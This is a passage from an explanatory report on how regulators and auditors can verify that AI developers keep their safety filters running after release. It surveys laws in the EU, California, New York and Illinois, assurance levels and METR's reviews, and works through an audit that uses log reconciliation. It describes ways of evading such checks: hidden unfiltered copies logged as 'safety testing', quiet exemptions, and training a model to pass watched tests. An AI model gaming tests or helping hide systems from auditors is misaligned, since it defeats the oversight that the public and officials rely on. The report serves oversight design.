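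A developer might not need to hide the job. Developers run models without filters for safety tests and for vetted customers, so a developer could record a favoured customer's requests as "safety testing". If an inspector reran those requests, the results would confirm that the answers were genuine. To catch the deception, the inspector would have to find out who received the answers.

This approach could eventually make it hard to hide a large unfiltered service from the official, but it would do much less to rule out a single copy running on 20 chips. To rule that out, she would depend mostly on the developer's controls over who can copy the weights, and on a witness coming forward.

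### Objections and replies

Developers may object that inspectors would gain access to their weights and their customers' conversations. A trusted cluster can reduce this risk by releasing only a pass or fail result. Baker and colleagues also suggest keeping conversations for only a few days, letting large customers store their own, or exempting small customers. Exempting small customers would work poorly for nerve agents, since a poisoner is likely to be a small customer. The monitoring devices could also be used for spying, so all sides would have to agree on a simple, open design and take random samples apart to check them.

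The strongest argument against the expense of verification is that nobody has shown that the technical layers work. Baker and colleagues reply that the lack of verification already has drawbacks. The United States restricts chip exports to whole countries, which blocks harmless uses too, and reliable checks on how buyers use chips might allow more sales.

Cameras, interviews and chip tracking could also give governments far too much information about companies and their staff. The usual reply is to monitor only very large collections of chips, but that would miss the small deployments that worry the official. Extending the checks to collections of tens of chips would also mean monitoring consumers, because 100 high-end gaming cards have as much computing power as 33 H100s.

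Chips that need licences raise the same fear the Pentagon had about Anthropic, that an outsider could switch off a system the user relied on. Whoever grants the licences could shut down a rival's data centres, and so could a hacker who stole the key used to grant them. One safeguard is to require several parties to agree before anyone withholds a licence. Alternatively, the developer's own chips could grant the licences while the inspector watches. She would then see how many chips were in use but couldn't stop any of them.

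## What regulators and auditors can require

Most of the checks described so far need the developer's cooperation. As of December 2026, the law requires large developers to describe their safeguards but rarely requires them to prove that the safeguards are running.

### What the laws require after release

The table answers four questions that the official in the nerve-agent example would ask about any law.

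| Law | Must the developer describe its safeguards? | Must it report a change? | May an authority inspect the live system? | Maximum penalty for a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, to the EU's AI Office | It must keep its documents current | The Commission may demand access to a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, in public | Within 30 days, if its safety framework changes | No such power | $1 million per violation |
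| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, in public | Within 30 days, if its safety framework changes | No such power | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) applies mainly to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert-level help with a chemical weapon that kills more than 50 people. A nerve-agent filter would therefore belong in the framework.

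A developer that raises the filter's threshold from 0.30 to 0.99 may not have to tell anyone, unless it committed to a particular threshold in its framework. It must publish a report when it releases a "substantially modified" model, but changing the threshold does not modify the model, and the developer describes in its own framework how it decides what is substantial. If an insider switched the filter off for a month and nobody was hurt, the developer would probably not have to report that as a critical safety incident either.

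SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. If the developer announces that the filter checks every request, unaware that an engineer has exempted a friend, the announcement is false but probably lawful. For a deliberate lie, the maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and a smaller share for larger ones. Only the attorney general can sue. A lawsuit might uncover internal records, but the attorney general would first need a reason to suspect a violation.

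The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes nearly the same core duties as California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California, and lets a new state office consider additional reporting requirements. The office is still small, but it could perhaps use that power to require notice when a developer weakens a filter. In September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the governor was also considering requiring safeguards such as a "kill switch". In November, the state's attorney general set up a separate unit to enforce the act, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

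The EU has the strongest powers of the three. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep technical documents up to date. The European Commission may evaluate a model itself through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can do this when documents aren't enough to establish whether a company complies, or to investigate systemic risks, but not as a routine inspection of every server. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. The fine for false information applies to answers to formal requests, so a company could be fined for a false claim on its blog only if the claim breached some other duty.

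The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework and a risk report for each of these models, and to update the report when a material change undermines its reasoning. Making a filter much weaker could well be such a change, so the code is more useful to the official here than either state law.

### The first audit requirement

In July 2026, Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring large AI developers to have a yearly independent audit from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The earlier laws in the other two states rely on what developers report about themselves (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

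It is less clear how much an auditor will see. An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from before enactment, gives the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The audit covers compliance with the act's duties, chiefly whether the developer has a framework and follows it. An auditor could argue that she needs the live filter settings to judge that, but the developer could reply that the written policies are enough.

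A bill introduced in July (New York State Assembly, 2026) would address this by letting the state office set the level of access. The auditor would also have to check whether the company's public statements conflict with her findings, which is close to what the official wants to know about the March announcement.

### Government tests before release

Federal testing is voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave agencies until 1 August to design a framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). The government could get a model up to 30 days before its wider release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026), and the National Security Agency would run classified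 tests (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). The order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or permits (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*).

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft were already sending models to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. CAISI's testers have switched models' safeguards off to find out what the models can do, and have left them on to see whether they hold. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

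A quick repair like that is good for users, but it replaces the system that was tested. Suppose a government team had finished testing Fable 5 on 8 June 2026, the day before its release. By the end of August, Anthropic had changed the model's safeguards at least three times without changing its weights. The team's findings about the model's abilities would have held up fairly well, but its findings about the filters would have been out of date within weeks. The team also could not have learned from tests in early June which customers Anthropic would exempt in July.

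### Four levels of assurance

An audit can continue after release. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much the auditor sees and how much she has to trust the company. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment |
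| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Some access to the model's internals, samples of logs, unredacted safety documents, interviews | Systems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models and training data, continuous monitoring, the right to examine any decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs everywhere, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Entirely new ways of cheating |

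At AAL-1, the auditor could measure how many nerve-agent questions the filter blocks, but she would have to rely on the company to tell her who is exempt. At AAL-2, she could check that the audited model is the one in public use and read a sample of the exemption decisions. Brundage and colleagues list "shadow systems with safeguards removed" among the things that AAL-4 could detect and AAL-2 could not. A secret copy for one favoured customer is one such system. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon.

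They recommend AAL-1 for leading AI systems in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. This seems a sensible start, since an AAL-2 audit would catch carelessness, which is probably more common than fraud. But a company that passed could not claim that the auditor had ruled out hidden exemptions.

Deeper access exposes more of a company's secrets, so auditors can work on its premises or on monitored devices, and the company can divide the evidence so that no single auditor sees all of it. The company shouldn't be able to watch the tests, or it could train its model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software for confidential evaluations on protected GPUs, though only with small models that weren't in commercial use. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator would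 get the full one. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

Who pays the auditor is a harder problem. An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if her fee doesn't depend on the result. Some professions consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. A specialist AI auditor could easily exceed that share, because so few companies build leading models.

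### What private access bought METR

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports using evidence that the public can't see. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

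Reviewers with this kind of access can still disagree with the company. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought the staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence. METR had seen some of that evidence through other work, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

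In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders without that data could hardly have made the estimate. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

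Readers can therefore learn what METR concluded and that it saw the data, but they can't repeat the calculation or judge whether another analyst would also have found a factor of two. The assessment wasn't about filters, but an audit of a filter would have the same problem. For example, readers might learn from the public report that 40 customers are exempt, but only the auditor would know who they are and whether the exemptions are justified. A second auditor with the same access could check the first one's judgement without publishing the names.

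### When the company rewrites its own rules

Audits of this kind measure a company largely against rules that it wrote and can change. In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to holding a model back if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer includes the same commitment to pause even if other companies don't.

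There are decent arguments for letting companies loosen their own safety rules. Early rules can be badly designed, as the first biology filter on Fable 5 was for people asking about their lab results. Anthropic also argued that the world may not be any safer if one careful company stops while its rivals continue. But a company feels the most pressure to loosen a rule when the rule is about to put it at a disadvantage, so outsiders can't rely much on a promise that the company can withdraw at that point.

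SB 53 allows such changes but requires developers to publish them. If the developer in the nerve-agent example dropped the filter from its framework on 1 April, it would have until 1 May to publish the new version and its reasons. Until then, the official could be relying on a commitment that no longer existed. The law also binds a company only to the framework it publishes under the statute, so a stricter voluntary policy in a separate document may not be enforceable in the same way.

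### An audit of one claim

Suppose the developer now claims that the nerve-agent filter will check every request in April except those from approved users. An auditor can test this claim. The numbers below are invented.

On the first day, 1 April, the auditor records the hashes of the weights, the filter and the settings. She lists every product that uses the model, including the fallback model, and gets the list of 40 approved accounts, with a reason and two approvers for each. She tests the filter on 500 harmful requests that the developer hasn't seen, and it blocks 480 of them. Attestations from the servers could show that the files they loaded match the hashes she recorded.

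**Triggers for a new check.** The auditor and the developer agree on which changes require a new check. Adding an approved account requires only a notice that gives the reason and names both approvers. If the developer changes the weights, the filter or its threshold, adds a product, or learns of a jailbreak that works repeatedly, the auditor's finding is suspended until she tests again.

During April, her colleagues test the filter unannounced by sending 300 blatantly prohibited requests from ordinary accounts, spread across products and days. The filter blocks them all. This makes it unlikely that the filter was off for 1% or more of ordinary traffic, but it doesn't show whether the filter was on for accounts her team doesn't have.

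**Change logs.** At the end of the month she compares records from separate systems. The billing system counted 10,000,000 requests. The filter's log contains 9,940,000, and the 40 approved accounts sent 58,000 that skipped the filter. That leaves

10,000,000 − 9,940,000 − 58,000 = 2,000

requests that nobody has explained. An incident record shows that the filter crashed for a few minutes on 9 April while the model kept answering, which accounts for 1,500. The change log shows that someone added another account to the exemption list on 12 April, with one approver instead of two, and removed it a week later. That account sent the other 500.

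Those 500 requests were 0.005% of the month's traffic, and her team's probes could not have found them. Comparing the records revealed them, but this would have failed if the insider had also kept the requests out of the billing system or sent them to an undeclared machine.

**Reporting exceptions.** The agreement requires the developer to report any failure of the filter within 72 hours, with the number of requests affected. The developer reported the crash on time but never reported the extra account. In her public summary, the auditor states that the claim was false for 2,000 requests, or 0.02% of the total, and gives both causes without naming the customer. The official gets the full version. The auditor will renew her finding for May only after the developer makes the service stop answering when the filter is down and makes its software reject any exemption without a second approver.

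Current law supports only some of this audit:

| Part of the audit | Legal support in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evidence on day one | Partial. California requires a public description of safeguards, and the European Commission can demand documents and access to the model. Neither state law requires hashes or a list of exemptions. |
| Triggers for a new check | Weak. California requires notice of a changed framework or a substantially modified model, which may not include a changed filter. The EU's code is broader, but voluntary. |
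| Unannounced tests | None in California or New York. The Commission can evaluate a model, but has no routine programme of secret tests. |
| Access to change logs | None in California or New York. The Commission could request them in an investigation, and auditors in Illinois may be able to from 2028. |
| Reporting of exceptions | Mostly none. Neither the crash nor the extra account would count as a critical safety incident in California unless harm followed. |
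| Penalty for a false report | Yes, if the developer knew or should have known that the statement was false. |

A developer can agree by contract to requirements that the law doesn't impose. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, especially for health and defence. A government that buys the model could then insist on seeing the change logs without waiting for a new law, but the contract would have to cover the version offered to the public as well as the government's own copy.
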